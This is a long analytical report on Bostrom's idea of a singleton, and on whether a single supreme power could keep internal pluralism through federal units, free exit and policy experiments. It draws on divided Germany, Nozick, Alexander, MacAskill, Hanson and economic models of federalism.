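# Preserving internal pluralism and experimentation under a single supreme power

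## What a singleton is and what rivalry among states corrects

A singleton is a world order in which a single decision-making agency stands at the highest level. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) sets out the concept and borrows the word from set theory, where it means a set with exactly one member. A world government is the most familiar candidate. States that compete can correct one another, because a badly governed state may fall behind its neighbours or lose its people to them, but a singleton would have no neighbours. Could one supreme power supply such corrections from within, through federal government, charter cities, protected dissent or deliberate variety in how its regions govern themselves? The answer depends first on what rivalry corrects and how reliably.

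### The concept

In Bostrom's definition of a singleton, the agency at the top can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. Whether an agency qualifies depends more on whether independent powers are within reach than on the size of its domain. A government of the whole Earth would not count as a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach, and many singletons could coexist in the universe if they were too far apart for causal contact.

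The definition leaves the form of the agency almost entirely open. A democratic world republic could satisfy it, and so could a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine if no other entity were strong enough to threaten it or thwart its plans. A singleton does not even need a ruler. Bostrom describes a moral code that requires its followers to favour one another. Once enough people follow the code and can check on compliance, outsiders may gain by joining, and it could spread to everyone. If the code also directs behaviour closely enough to coordinate the whole world, it is a singleton. A world in which every advanced culture came to hold the same basic values would be one too. These last two forms are awkward for anyone who wants pluralism, because agreement holds them together.

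Other forms of singleton leave more room for pluralism. Bostrom writes that a singleton "need not be monolithic". It could contain many independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants or their representatives could choose what it pursues. It might also be a machine that only enforces a few background conditions, such as security, and is almost invisible in daily life. Bostrom cautions against picturing every singleton as a large, rigid human bureaucracy inclined to expand its own powers, although he allows that some would be. In an earlier mailing-list post, *Re: SI: Singleton and programming*, he suggested that one possible goal for a singleton would be to leave people free to pursue their own ends without coercion. According to a wiki entry on the site GreaterWrong, a singleton could permit diverse forms of organisation, but only within strict limits.

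In this report, the centre is the supreme authority in the system under discussion, whether a national government or a singleton. A unit is a state, province, canton, city or community that partly governs itself under a centre. The floor is the set of strict limits, the minimum rules that the centre enforces on every unit.

A singleton differs from a unipolar order, in which one power far outweighs all others but need not fully control them. The United States after the Soviet collapse is the usual example. It had no equal, but it could not set China's taxes or redraw its provinces. A singleton is the limiting case of a unipolar order, but the difference between them is large. In a unipolar order that falls short of this limit, people can still flee to weaker states and compare their own government with others.

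### Reasons for wanting one and reasons for fear

According to Bostrom, any singleton could solve global coordination problems, in which agencies each pursue their own advantage and together produce a result that is bad for all. His examples are arms races, a scramble to colonise space that would use up common resources, and one state or group using a decisive technological lead against everyone else. He adds that evolutionary pressure among competing agents may lead to dystopian outcomes, which a singleton could prevent by changing which traits and behaviour the environment rewards.

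His main fear is simple. Any state can turn bad, but if a singleton turns bad a whole civilisation does, and "all the eggs are in one basket". In a divided world several processes limit the damage. Competitors may overtake a state that stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system. Other states may invade it or intervene. Part of its population may emigrate. Technology and science from abroad may filter in. More flourishing societies may serve as a model for reformers or revolutionaries at home. Each of these is a corrective channel, a way in which the existence of other societies limits or repairs one society's errors, and none of them would operate in a bad singleton. (Historians have made a related argument about Europe's long division into many states.)

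Emigration and the threat of invasion raise the stakes for rulers, who stand to lose more if their institutions fail. Foreign examples and foreign technology supply knowledge, which rulers can ignore. Being overtaken has an effect only if somebody with power minds. These channels do not always favour the better society, since a strong and cruel neighbour can invade a decent one. Bostrom sees no firm reason to suppose that evolutionary pressures always push in desirable directions. Selection is the process by which some institutions spread and others shrink because of how they perform. In his account, it is both something a singleton might tame and part of what the world would lose.

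He lists other disadvantages. An extra layer of government may add more bureaucracy and waste than coordination saves, depending on the kind of singleton and the severity of the problems it solves. Trying to create a singleton by force against powerful opponents is also risky. Once formed, it might be "perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it stop internal challengers from emerging. That would be an extreme case of lock-in, where values or institutions become very hard to change for a very long time. A bad singleton of this kind would be much worse than a bad government that rivals can outlast, because it would have no rivals and no expected end.

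### The channels at work in divided Germany

Germany between 1949 and 1990 is probably as close to a test of these channels as history will offer. One nation with a common language was divided into two states. The German Democratic Republic (GDR) in the east had a centrally planned economy under its ruling communist party, the SED, and the Federal Republic in the west had a market economy. The two territories had been about equally rich before the division. *Falling Behind* (Sleifer 2003) puts East German income per head in 1936 at 103 per cent of the West German level.

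By 1950 East German output per head had fallen to about 56 per cent of the western figure, and central planning can explain only part of that fall. The Soviet Union dismantled factories and took reparations out of current production, and the division of the country separated firms from their suppliers. Historians still disagree about how much these burdens mattered. The labour-history association ITH, in *René Kuczynski Prize 2007*, describes one camp that blames them for the East's backwardness and another that blames planning. The record after 1950 is better evidence about the system itself. Sleifer shows that output per worker kept falling relative to the West. The GDR kept output per head near 56 per cent of the western figure until 1989 through high labour effort, with more women in work and longer hours.

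So West Germany was well ahead for the GDR's entire existence, and its lead had some effect on East German policy. In 1958 the GDR's leader, Walter Ulbricht, declared that the chief economic task was to overtake West Germany by 1961 in consumption per head of all important foods and consumer goods. Between 1963 and 1967 the government introduced a programme that decentralised some economic decisions, but from 1971 it took them back. Sleifer gives a reason why falling behind did not force a deeper change. A state firm that overspent could bargain for subsidies, lower taxes or better prices, so inefficient firms survived. Planners also backed whatever technical path they thought most promising. When they chose wrongly, comparison with West Germany could reveal the failure, but the GDR had few alternatives of its own to turn to.

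Figures that might have embarrassed the leadership were also scarce. According to Heske's *Volkswirtschaftliche Gesamtrechnung DDR 1950-1989*, the national accounts were among the GDR's most secret statistics, and the statistical yearbooks published only a few selected numbers from them. *The Nasty Gap*, by the economic research institute IWH, notes that shortly before the GDR's end its economy was much worse than many studies, including Western ones, had estimated.

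Outside intervention mostly worked against correction. Soviet troops put down the workers' uprising of June 1953, and Soviet interests shaped East German industry. Sleifer's example is a steel centre at Eisenhüttenstadt, near the Polish border. Rostock, on the coast, would have been more efficient because it could have used Swedish ore, but Moscow did not want the centre there, and the inland site left the GDR more dependent on Soviet supplies. West Germany bought the freedom of political prisoners with deliveries of goods. Stiftung Berliner Mauer's *Flight & Division* recounts, however, that in the 1970s the West German government chose rapprochement with the GDR over pressing for free movement.

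Emigration was the channel that the regime feared most. About 2.7 million people went west between 1949 and August 1961, according to the archive German History in Documents and Images, with a peak of around 330,000 in 1953; Limbach's *Unsettled Germans* (2011) puts the total above three million. Around half of those who left were under 25, and the city of Berlin's history page, *Construction of the Berlin Wall*, describes the GDR as on the brink of social and economic collapse. For nearly three decades, the main result of mass emigration was a better-guarded border. The leadership sealed the inner German border in 1952, made "flight from the republic" a crime with severe penalties in 1957, according to Country Studies, and built the Berlin Wall on 13 August 1961. A further 787,000 people reached the West between then and November 1989, according to Stiftung Berliner Mauer. That is about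 28,000 a year, compared with some 225,000 a year before the Wall.

Western technology reached the communist bloc largely by theft. Western governments restricted exports of advanced goods, and the ordinary routes by which techniques spread, such as trade and foreign investment, were mostly missing. East Germany's foreign intelligence service therefore collected industrial secrets. Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, matched the information that informants sent back between 1970 and 1989 to productivity in each branch of industry. They estimate that without the espionage the ratio of East to West German total factor productivity (output relative to the labour and capital that went into it) would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War. A few high-quality items accounted for most of the benefit. The stolen technology helped a failing system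 to keep going but did not reform it. Their 2017 working paper also found that spying tended to crowd out East Germany's own research, and the gap in productivity remained wide.

The western example influenced East Germany's population far more than its rulers. Before the Wall was built, roughly half a million people crossed between East and West Berlin every day, in both directions, and could compare living conditions. East Germans came to demand western living standards. Their leaders could hardly respond to that demand because, according to Stiftung Berliner Mauer, a reasonable reaction to the emigration to the West would have cast doubt on the socialist state and its planned economy.

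In 1989 example and emigration finally took effect together. From May, thousands of East Germans escaped through Hungary into Austria or occupied West German embassies in Budapest, Prague and Warsaw, while growing crowds at home demonstrated for democracy and the right to travel. The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*, points out that East Germans had earlier experienced leaving and protesting mainly as alternatives, but this time the two combined to bring down the regime. Soviet troops stayed in their barracks. The Wall fell on 9 November, and on 3 October 1990 the GDR joined the Federal Republic.

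Two of the five channels, then, accounted for most of the correction, and they needed forty years in unusually favourable conditions. West Germany maintained a single German citizenship, so refugees from the East had somewhere to go, and they already spoke the language. Few badly governed countries have such a neighbour. The correction was also incomplete. Output per head in the East collapsed to 31 per cent of the western level by 1991, when the planned economy gave way to the market, and three decades after unification IWH still found the region 20 to 25 per cent poorer than the West.

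### An internal ecology

Bostrom suggests in a single parenthetical sentence that a good singleton might deliberately maintain an "internal ecology" of different societies, along with regional diversity, to reduce the hazard that comes with the loss of rivals. Elsewhere in the note, he says that a superintelligent singleton might use evolutionary algorithms and other means to increase its internal diversity if that helped it achieve its goals. This is designed diversity, meaning variety that a centre deliberately creates, licenses or protects.

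The suggestion relies on a good singleton, but the channels matter most under a bad one. It makes more sense as a precaution that a well-meaning centre takes early, against its own later decline or mistakes it cannot yet see. Even then, the channels would work differently inside a singleton than they do among separate states. People could still exit, meaning leave one unit to live under another's rules, but they could not leave the centre. East Germans who reached Hamburg, by contrast, were beyond the SED's power. Protecting variety also protects holdouts, which are units that keep a practice after most others have abandoned it. That practice may be valuable or abusive, and the height of the floor determines which holdouts survive.

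Each channel nonetheless has a plausible counterpart under a single power. The German case suggests what each counterpart would need in order to work.

| Channel among rival states | In Germany, 1949–1990 | Possible substitute inside one power | What the substitute needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being overtaken | Produced targets and a short-lived reform | Comparison of units' results | Honest public figures, and rulers who lose something by a poor showing |
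| Outside intervention | Soviet power upheld the regime until 1989 | Central intervention in a failing unit | A centre that can tell failure from mere difference |
| Emigration | Led first to the Wall, then helped to end the state | Free movement between units | Open borders, and units willing to admit newcomers |
| Inflow of technology | Came mainly through espionage, with a modest gain | Copying between units | Open records, and the skill to use what others have found |
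| Example to reformers | Shaped popular demands, with little effect on the leadership | Pilot schemes | Freedom to try what the centre has not yet approved, and to publicise the result |

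## Proposals for many societies under one guarantor

Bostrom mentions the internal ecology only in a single parenthesis, but other writers have worked out something like it in detail. In their designs, many societies live side by side under their own rules, and a common authority or set of rules keeps them from harming one another. Most of these writers were thinking about liberty or moral progress rather than a singleton, but they faced problems that a singleton would also face, above all how to decide what societies may not do to their members and how members can leave.

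### Mill's experiments in living

John Stuart Mill opened *On Liberty* (1859) with a line from Wilhelm von Humboldt on the importance of human development "in its richest diversity". In the third chapter, *Of Individuality as One of the Elements of Well Being*, Mill argues that people need to compare different opinions because they are fallible and most of their truths are half-truths. He extends this reasoning to conduct, arguing that there should be "different experiments of living" and that anyone should be free to test a way of life in practice, short of injuring others.

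Mill writes about individuals experimenting within one country and offers no plan for separate societies. He also calls diversity a good only until people have become far better at seeing every side of a question. A ruler who believed that this had happened could cite Mill to justify ending the experiments.

### Nozick's framework for utopia

The American philosopher Robert Nozick moved the experiment from the individual to the whole community in Part III of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He starts with a thought experiment in which you imagine any world you like and fill it with people who each have the same power. They may stay or leave for a world they imagine themselves, whose inhabitants may also leave. A world is stable if nobody in it can imagine another lasting world that they would rather live in. Nozick calls a world an "association" if its people may freely leave and an "east-berlin"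 if it bars some of them from leaving.

A stable association cannot have an absolute monarch who exploits the other members, because they would leave together for a copy of the world without him. More generally, no group inside a stable association could do better by seceding. Associations also compete for members. Suppose the existing members would gain V from a newcomer and would have to give up C to attract him. They admit him only if V is at least as large as C. If C is smaller than V, another association that values him equally can offer a little more, and the bidding continues until C equals V. Each person then receives what his presence is worth to the others, as workers do in the economist's model of a competitive labour market. Nozick presents this as an intuitive argument and concedes that he has not proved that stable associations exist.

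The bidding fails if the creator of a world fills it with people who want above all to live there as abject slaves, because no rival could tempt them away. Nozick excludes this case by stipulating that the creator may not give the inhabitants such wants, or a past that he knows will produce them. Nobody can exclude it in practice, because real communities raise children and real governments run schools, and both shape what people want.

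Nozick calls the real-world version of the model the framework. It is a wide range of communities that people can join if the members accept them and leave if they wish. He notes that, unlike in the model, communities can attack one another, it is hard to move or to find out what other communities are like, and some communities will try to keep their members ignorant of the alternatives.

Part of Nozick's case for the framework concerns the knowledge needed to find the best society. People using a design device think out what the best society would be and pattern everything on the answer. Nozick thinks human beings are far too complicated for this, and he asks the reader to imagine cavemen settling the best possible society for all time. A filter device starts from many candidates and eliminates the bad ones. It generally takes less knowledge to build, since its makers need only recognise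 some things they do not want. In the framework, people do the filtering themselves by trying out communities and leaving or altering the ones they dislike, so some communities empty while others flourish and are imitated. As the surviving communities improve, ideas for new ones often improve too. People can also return to a pattern they once abandoned if conditions change, which biological evolution cannot easily do with a lost mutation.

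A filter's results depend on which candidates enter it and which ones it removes. Nozick's filter removes communities that members dislike enough to leave. It doesn't remove a community that suits its members but harms its neighbours, so he also needs a central authority. The filter also doesn't guarantee a supply of new candidates, and Nozick accepts that people under the framework are free to stagnate.

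The communities need not be liberal. One may restrict books or sexual behaviour, and a small communist community may refuse to let any member opt out of equal sharing. Nozick thinks that a nation may not impose such rules, because its citizens can ignore one another's conduct, while members of a face-to-face community cannot. He also recognises that telling someone to leave a community that changed after they had spent half a lifetime there demands much more than telling them not to join. As a remedy, he suggests that people who join can insist on a contract clause that compensates them if the community later departs from its agreed structure.

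The central authority prevents communities from seizing one another's people or property, settles disputes that they cannot settle peacefully, and enforces each person's right to leave. Nozick admits that enforcing this right gets complicated. A person who wants to leave may owe the community for an education, or may be escaping a punishment. Children must somehow learn what other communities exist, although their parents may not want them to hear of a sexually free one a hundred miles away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* describes later work in which he held that a society should use coercion only to enforce an "ethics of respect", a set of negative rights (rights against interference). The main question for anyone worried about a singleton is how to control an authority strong enough to do its job, and Nozick has nothing to add on this to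 the standard literature on federations and checks and balances.

### Alexander's Archipelago

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander proposed a more detailed version in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014, mirrored on Slate Star Codex Abridged). He starts with a weakness in Mill's limit. If only violence and theft count as harm, a government can't restrict billboards that lead people to smoke, but if indirect harms count too, almost anything qualifies. Some people then want to ban gay marriage and others want to ban religious schools, because of their supposed effects on society, and the arguments never end. Alexander would let people who disagree live under different rules. He imagines a wizard who reveals an uninhabited archipelago and gives a ship to any like-minded group large enough to start a self-sustaining colony. Each colony's charter may establish any form of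 government, from absolute monarchy to direct democracy.

A united government, UniGov, polices relations between communities. The communities pay for a common army whose only job is to stop anyone who invades a neighbour. UniGov also stops pollution that crosses borders and prevents one community from broadcasting material at another that does not want it. Each community decides how much contact it has with the others. Because some parents would move to a high-tax community for its schools and leave once their children had finished, UniGov charges such leavers extra tax.

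UniGov's most important task is protecting children. In Alexander's example, a girl in a conservative Christian community turns out to be an atheist and a lesbian. She can walk into a UniGov embassy and get free transport to a community that suits her better. If anyone in her home community coerces her to stay, UniGov burns the city. An abused child may not know that escape is possible, so UniGov also enforces strict laws on child-rearing and sends a teacher to every community. The teacher explains how to reach an embassy and describes the other communities, starting with the capital, which must take anyone who asks.

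The open capital fills a gap in Nozick's design, because a right to leave is worth little if every other community may refuse entry, as most of Alexander's may. UniGov's guarantee is credible because it is ready to destroy a city over one emigrant, but that readiness would make a corrupt UniGov terrifying. The safeguards in the story are a wizard who doesn't want to rule and a population that is patriotic about the Archipelago as a whole. Alexander calls the proposal an interesting exercise and doubts that it is a practical solution, since the world has no empty frontier and people with homes, jobs and friends seldom move for politics. He has more hope for subcultures and online communities, which people can join without moving.

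### MacAskill's exploratory world

The philosopher William MacAskill favors variety because he fears lock-in. According to Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), his book *What We Owe the Future* starts from the premises that society is now relatively plastic, that people can shape its future values, and that history tends to move from early plasticity to later rigidity. MacAskill compares society to molten glass, which can take many shapes until it cools. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said that if the Nazis had won the war, people today would be congratulating themselves on their moral progress. He concludes that nobody should lock in present Western values either.

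Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* quotes passages from the book that describe its ideal, a "long reflection". Humanity would reach a stable state, safe from calamity, and debate the nature of the good life before doing anything irreversible, for many centuries if necessary. Until then, it should prevent smaller lock-ins and increase cultural and political diversity. According to Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, MacAskill favours free speech, which lets better ideas spread; "fairly free migration", which lets people leave unattractive societies; and charter cities, which might host some of the experiments. However, he does not want raw competition to determine which societies win, because higher fertility or faster growth does not show that a society is better.

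Such a world has to fix some things to keep the rest open. If one society may conquer the others, or forbid its citizens to speak or leave, exploration ends. MacAskill would therefore lock in certain institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values, which he calls the lock-in paradox. Nozick faced the same problem when he asked whether people could replace his voluntary framework with a compulsory one. He answered that the framework should stay voluntary permanently, and that this rigidity is acceptable because the framework is general enough to allow many kinds of life. His answer depends on the fixed rules being neutral. Free speech and open migration are not quite neutral, since a closed religious community may reasonably see both as threats to its survival.

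MacAskill's book is vague about who would keep any of this in place. Schliesser (2022), in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, complains that MacAskill shows remarkably little theoretical interest in social institutions. MacAskill's political experimentalism amounts to "increasing cultural and intellectual diversity", and the only political experiment he mentions with approval is Deng Xiaoping's special zones in China. Schliesser also finds a tension in the argument. MacAskill criticises world government partly on the ground that military rivalry produces useful technology, but two chapters earlier he worries that a great-power war could lead to extinction. The complaint seems fair, because somebody has to stop the conquests that would end exploration, and an authority able to do that everywhere would be close to the world government MacAskill distrusts.

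MacAskill wants the values that guide the future to be "open-minded, ecumenical, and morally exploratory". Schliesser (2023), in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, replies that accepting deep moral disagreement means tolerating close-minded and morally cautious people too. Many of them will find the ends of MacAskill's project repugnant, and Schliesser expects them to resist it.

MacAskill restated his goal in *Viatopia* (2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. He defines viatopia as a halfway stage at which society is "on track for a near-best future", even if nobody yet knows what that future would contain. The long reflection is one form viatopia could take. Utopians instead aim at a particular end state, and they have a poor record of guessing what later generations will admire. Protopians solve the most urgent problems one by one, which MacAskill thinks gives too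 little guidance when many huge problems arrive together, as he expects during the transition to superintelligent AI.

MacAskill suggests that goods such as material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and very low catastrophic risk would benefit a society whatever its destination. The society would also need ways to steer, including keeping a wide variety of futures possible and structuring debate so that better arguments win over time. Finally, it would need enough stability that nobody can easily overturn these structures, which raises the lock-in paradox again. He calls the list provisional and leaves concrete proposals to later essays, so Schliesser's complaint about institutions also applies to the new concept.

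### Hanson's help for heretics

Mill, Nozick and Alexander allow variety and mostly assume that people will supply it. The economist Robin Hanson, who believes that selection among cultures has become weak, thinks societies should encourage it. *Authorized Heretics*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, starts from two effects of social norms. A norm stops people from varying the behaviour it governs, but a good norm can also improve the conditions under which other behaviours evolve. Hanson concludes that cultures need to enforce norms, and that the world needs a steady supply of new cultures to find out which norms are good.

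Hanson proposes that people who stay in a culture must obey it, while those serious about starting another should get generous help. People cannot declare a new culture just to escape a particular rule, such as a toddler's bedtime. A group qualifies if it has enough sufficiently independent members, tries to be insular enough to give the new culture a chance, and sticks with the attempt for a while. People still planning to break away also get some latitude, but less.

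Overcoming Bias' *Pay Pariah Cults?* proposes paying people to create or join viable cultures that differ from the dominant one. If parents all choose DNA by similar standards, the average child may be better adapted, but the population will vary less and natural selection will have less to work on. Hanson argues that cultures moving towards the world average have the same effect on humanity as a whole. Under his proposal, differences in food, clothes, melodies or furniture would earn little, while contrary stances on war, slavery, democracy, death and gender equality would earn more. Society would still discourage lone deviants, but it would reward a large, coordinated deviation that might grow into a lasting culture.

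The price difference is the best idea in the scheme. A centre that wanted to look pluralist could easily license variety in cuisine and costume, but that would teach it almost nothing about government. The principle has troubling implications, though. Hanson applies it to Sweden's Covid policy and Iran's legal organ sales, but also to military aggression and to adults who have sex with teenagers. He admits that people would refuse because most see the norms in question as well-established moral truths, not as tentative guesses that might benefit from testing, and are far more attached to their own culture than to humanity's long-term adaptiveness. He expects the dominant world civilisation to fall over the coming centuries for these reasons.

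A commenter at Overcoming Bias argued that no culture gains by spinning off its own competitors, so selection will not favour the generosity that Hanson predicts. A reply, apparently Hanson's, pointed out that biological evolution has already led species to support the creation of new ones. The objection matters less under a singleton, where the centre could finance breakaways out of general taxation and no culture would have to pay for its rivals. Commenters also raised a harder problem. A good culture may do badly for its first fifty years, and until then nobody can tell it from one that will keep doing badly, so a centre that funded experiments would have to keep paying for apparent failures.

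### The designs compared

| Design | Who may found a society | The floor | Who enforces it | How people leave | Who judges results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mill | Any individual may try a way of life | No injury to others | The one country's government | By giving up the experiment | Anyone who compares the outcomes |
| Nozick | Any group that attracts willing members | No aggression between communities, and a right to leave | A minimal central authority | By right, subject to debts and other obligations | Members, by staying or going |
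| Alexander | Any like-minded group large enough to sustain a colony | No war, cross-border pollution or unwanted broadcasts; strict rules on child-rearing | UniGov and its army | Free transport from an embassy, with the capital open to all | Members, by staying or going |
| MacAskill | Left open, with charter cities as one route | Free speech, fairly free migration and no early lock-in | Left open | By migration | People who reflect and argue over a long period |
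| Hanson | A group with enough members, independence, insularity and persistence | Ordinary norms for those who stay; limits on breakaways left open | The parent culture | By founding or joining a breakaway | Nobody; cultures survive or disappear |

Different methods of judging can lead to opposite verdicts on the same society. Suppose a community keeps its daughters out of school, marries them off young, and grows quickly because its families are large. It may be a success by Hanson's standard, and it can also pass Nozick's test as long as the daughters stay. MacAskill would deny that growth proves anything in its favour, but he names no body with the power to act on that judgement. The floor determines whether the community is allowed to exist.

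### How high should the floor be?

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas defends a very low minimum standard for how groups treat their members. In a passage from *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003) that Schliesser quotes, he writes that the worst fate a person might have to endure is to be unable to avoid acting against conscience. He concludes that people have a more basic interest in not having to serve ends they find repugnant than in choosing their own. A group may therefore live by illiberal rules, in his view, if its members are free to leave. It need not prepare children for life elsewhere or make leaving easy. He acknowledges that this tolerance will leave some people in harsh conditions, but argues that a central power strong enough to forbid every local abuse could also impose its own abuses on everyone. No single authority controls his archipelago, so he would presumably not want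 a singleton to guarantee it.

Susan Moller Okin, a feminist political philosopher, criticized the reliance on exit in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002). In many traditional groups, she argued, girls receive less schooling than boys, marry earlier, and grow up believing that they should be subordinate. A woman who leaves may lose her family and her livelihood. The people with the strongest reasons to leave are often the least able to leave, or even to want to. Okin's argument also undermines Nozick's bidding mechanism, because a community has to offer good terms only to members whom another community could attract. A woman without money, schooling or knowledge of the outside is not one of them, and she resembles the contented slave, whom Nozick excluded by stipulation.

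Okin is more convincing about upbringing. A child does not choose the community that forms her wants, so her failure to leave it later is weak evidence of consent. But Kukathas makes the stronger case about the dangers of letting an authority intervene. Australian governments removed Aboriginal children from their families for much of the twentieth century, and many officials believed they were acting for the children's good. An authority with the same confidence and no outside critics could do this to any community on Earth.

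Alexander's embassies and compulsory classes are meant to answer Okin's objection while leaving adults alone. They would help, but someone who leaves with a free ticket may still lack the language, a trade or a family in the new community. The classes would also destroy communities whose way of life depends on children not knowing about the outside world, even though UniGov promises each community control over its contact with outsiders. Even ordinary schooling can have this effect. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the United States Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to end their children's formal education after the eighth grade, largely because high school threatened the community's religious way of life.

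A higher floor therefore protects more people but rules out more experiments. One commenter at Overcoming Bias doubted that modern states would tolerate deep diversity, and listed practices that were once widespread: slavery, the killing of daughters for sex before marriage, the denial of education to women, the punishment of homosexuals, and arranged marriage. Hanson apparently replied that his proposal is "a big ask, and thus a long shot". Hardly anyone would want most of these practices back for the sake of variety. But arranged marriage between willing adults is easier to defend, and a floor that forbade everything on the list would forbid it too.

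A centre also bases the floor on its own moral beliefs. Where those beliefs are wrong, the floor probably will be too, and experiments would be most useful there. A world authority that based its floor on respectable European opinion in 1730 would have allowed slavery and punished homosexuality. Benjamin Lay, the Quaker abolitionist whom MacAskill holds up as a model of moral courage, seemed like a crank to his contemporaries.

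Part of the conflict eases if the floor protects people's capacity to leave and otherwise places few limits on how adults live. Such a floor would guarantee physical safety, some schooling, knowledge of other communities and a place that must admit anyone. It would heavily constrain how communities raise children, and the Amish would have reason to object. It would still permit monasteries, communes and strict religious towns whose adult members could leave. Nozick suggests in a footnote that different parts of a country might try slightly different frameworks and adjust them after seeing how the others work out, although some common framework would remain above them all. A centre could then learn whether it had set the floor too high or too low, but some children would be growing up under the lower floor during the comparison.

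## Why federal units experiment, and why they may experiment too little

Nozick and Alexander give communities the freedom to try new rules and expect them to use it. American lawyers and economists have long expected U.S. states to do the same. They usually cite Justice Brandeis's dissent in New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann (1932) to support this view.

In 1925 Oklahoma declared the manufacture of ice for sale a public business and required new entrants to get a licence, which the state could refuse where the existing supply was adequate. Ernest Liebmann started making ice without a licence. He argued that the law interfered arbitrarily with his liberty, contrary to the Fourteenth Amendment, as Teaching American History's *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* explains. The majority in the U.S. Supreme Court's *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932) agreed, holding that selling ice was an essentially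 private business and that a legislature could not limit the number of sellers to control competition.

Justice Louis Brandeis dissented because he thought legislatures should decide whether competition had become destructive. In his view, one advantage of federalism was that a single brave state could, with its citizens' consent, "serve as a laboratory" and try new social and economic policies "without risk to the rest of the country". The Center for the Study of Federalism's *New State Ice Company v. Liebmann (1932)* points out that he wanted the federal government to have the power to experiment too.

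Conversable Economist's *States as the Laboratories of Democracy* (2015) presents it as ironic that such a famous defence of federalism comes from a dissent. A national court had just blocked Oklahoma's experiment. Later decisions gave legislatures wide power to regulate business, so that ruling has little force today, although the Court never overruled it.

Brandeis explained why a state should be allowed to experiment. He did not explain why it would want to.

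### A trial that nobody runs

Suppose ten units share a problem. Trying a new policy costs a unit 6 and succeeds half the time. A success is worth 10 to each of the ten units, because the other nine can copy it for free. A unit that counts only its own benefit expects 5 from the trial, which is less than the cost, so it sensibly declines. If every unit reasons this way, the trial doesn't happen, even though the ten together would expect a benefit of 50.

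The units may lose more than one trial in this way. Suppose several policies each have an independent 50% chance of solving the problem, and one success is enough. The first trial adds 50 to the units' combined expected gain. A second helps only if the first fails, so it adds 25. A third adds 12.5 and a fourth 6.25, which is still slightly more than a trial costs. An authority that counted everyone's gains would run four trials, for an expected net gain of about 70, while the separate units would run none.

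If a trial cost 4, one unit would run one for its own benefit. The others would then free-ride by waiting for its results, because a second trial would be worth only 2.5 to the unit that ran it. A centre could pay units to experiment, but the subsidy needed rises quickly with each additional trial. At the original cost of 6, a subsidy of just over 1 would persuade one unit to run a trial. If a unit knew that three others were already running trials, it would want about 5.4, nearly the whole cost.

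The example assumes that governments see one another's results and can copy them easily. Copying is sometimes that easy. Strumpf (2002), in *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?*, notes that ten states adopted a 1931 California trade law word for word, including two serious typographical errors.

### Politicians who fear failure

Susan Rose-Ackerman, an economist and legal scholar, raised these doubts about federalism in *Risk Taking and Reelection* (1980). The politicians in her model want to stay in office, and their rewards depend on how their policies perform compared with those of neighbouring governments. According to Wiseman and Owen in *Federal Laboratories of Democracy*, she concluded that local governments are unlikely to innovate efficiently on their own because of fear of risk, free-riding and other problems. Uncoordinated governments may also waste effort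 by duplicating each other's trials.

The risk of losing office can deter a politician from running a trial even when nobody else could run it. *Political decentralization and policy experimentation* (Cai and Treisman, 2007), a working paper published in a journal in 2009, includes a version of its model in which voters judge only results and vote out a government whose costly experiment fails. For example, a governor with a 60 per cent chance of re-election if she changes nothing would refuse a trial with a 50 per cent chance of success, however much her voters would gain if it succeeded. A national leader who needs to win only two of three regions, by contrast, can survive a failure in one of them.

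High stakes give a governor reason to repair a policy that is visibly failing, but also to leave a tolerable one alone. Competition between units may therefore not keep them improving.

### A centre that can try only one policy

In Strumpf's model, unlike Rose-Ackerman's, politicians respond to one another's choices. In each of two periods, two regions choose between a safe policy with a known payoff and an experimental policy with an uncertain one. The experimental payoffs are correlated, so each region can learn something about its own likely payoff from the other's result. Regional governments each maximise their own region's payoff, while a central government maximises the total but has to use the same policy in both regions.

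Strumpf proves that the centre experiments more than the separate regions only if the correlation between regions' policy outcomes is high enough. Similar regions can learn a lot from each other, so each is tempted to wait for the other to experiment. The centre has no neighbour to wait for, and when regions are similar, a policy that works in one will probably work in the other. If the regions are very different, a uniform experiment will suit one of them badly, so the centre is more cautious. Adding regions favours central experimentation, because each region is more tempted to free-ride and a nationwide trial yields more information.

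Free-riding can also increase experimentation. Suppose there are two untested policies, A and B. A region whose neighbour is trying A will learn about A anyway, so it may gain more by trying B. Strumpf sees this as a new basis for Brandeis's claim, since self-interest alone leads regions to try different policies. In his model, the centre cannot do the same because it tries one policy at a time.

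He also considers whether ambitious governors would experiment more to outshine their neighbours. They would if voters rewarded the most successful new policy. But if voters rewarded the best current results, however a governor achieved them, governors would experiment less, because the safe policy usually does better in the short run.

Much depends on the assumption that a central government must treat every region alike. Strumpf gives four reasons for it. Constitutions reserve some powers to local governments. Regions chosen for the least promising trials will resist. A central government may be unable to monitor and evaluate many policies at once. And he says central policies in industrialised countries are almost always uniform in practice. The constitutional reason would apply to a singleton only if it had limited its own powers. Resistance and poor information could hinder it as much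 as any other government.

### A centre that can vary policy

Cai and Treisman argue that centralised governments need not impose uniform policies. Even Stalin's government provided schooling in local languages in the non-Russian republics. Britain, one of the more centralised democracies, ran well over 100 local pilot schemes in the five years before a 2003 survey, whose author worried that the country might run out of places untouched by pilots. In the 1970s the Soviet leadership let Eduard Shevardnadze, the party chief in Georgia, try Hungarian methods of farm management. Agricultural production rose sharply, the government extended the scheme to the rest of Georgia, and in 1982 it became a model for the whole Soviet Union. China's local pilots are an even larger example.

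Cai and Treisman compare separate governments with a centre that can set a different policy in each district. Their model has three districts and two periods. The existing policy is worth 0. An experiment brings a gain if it succeeds and a loss if it fails, and any district can use a successful policy in the second period. Candidates win votes by promising programmes of experiments. A local candidate has to please one district, while a candidate for central office has to please two of the three.

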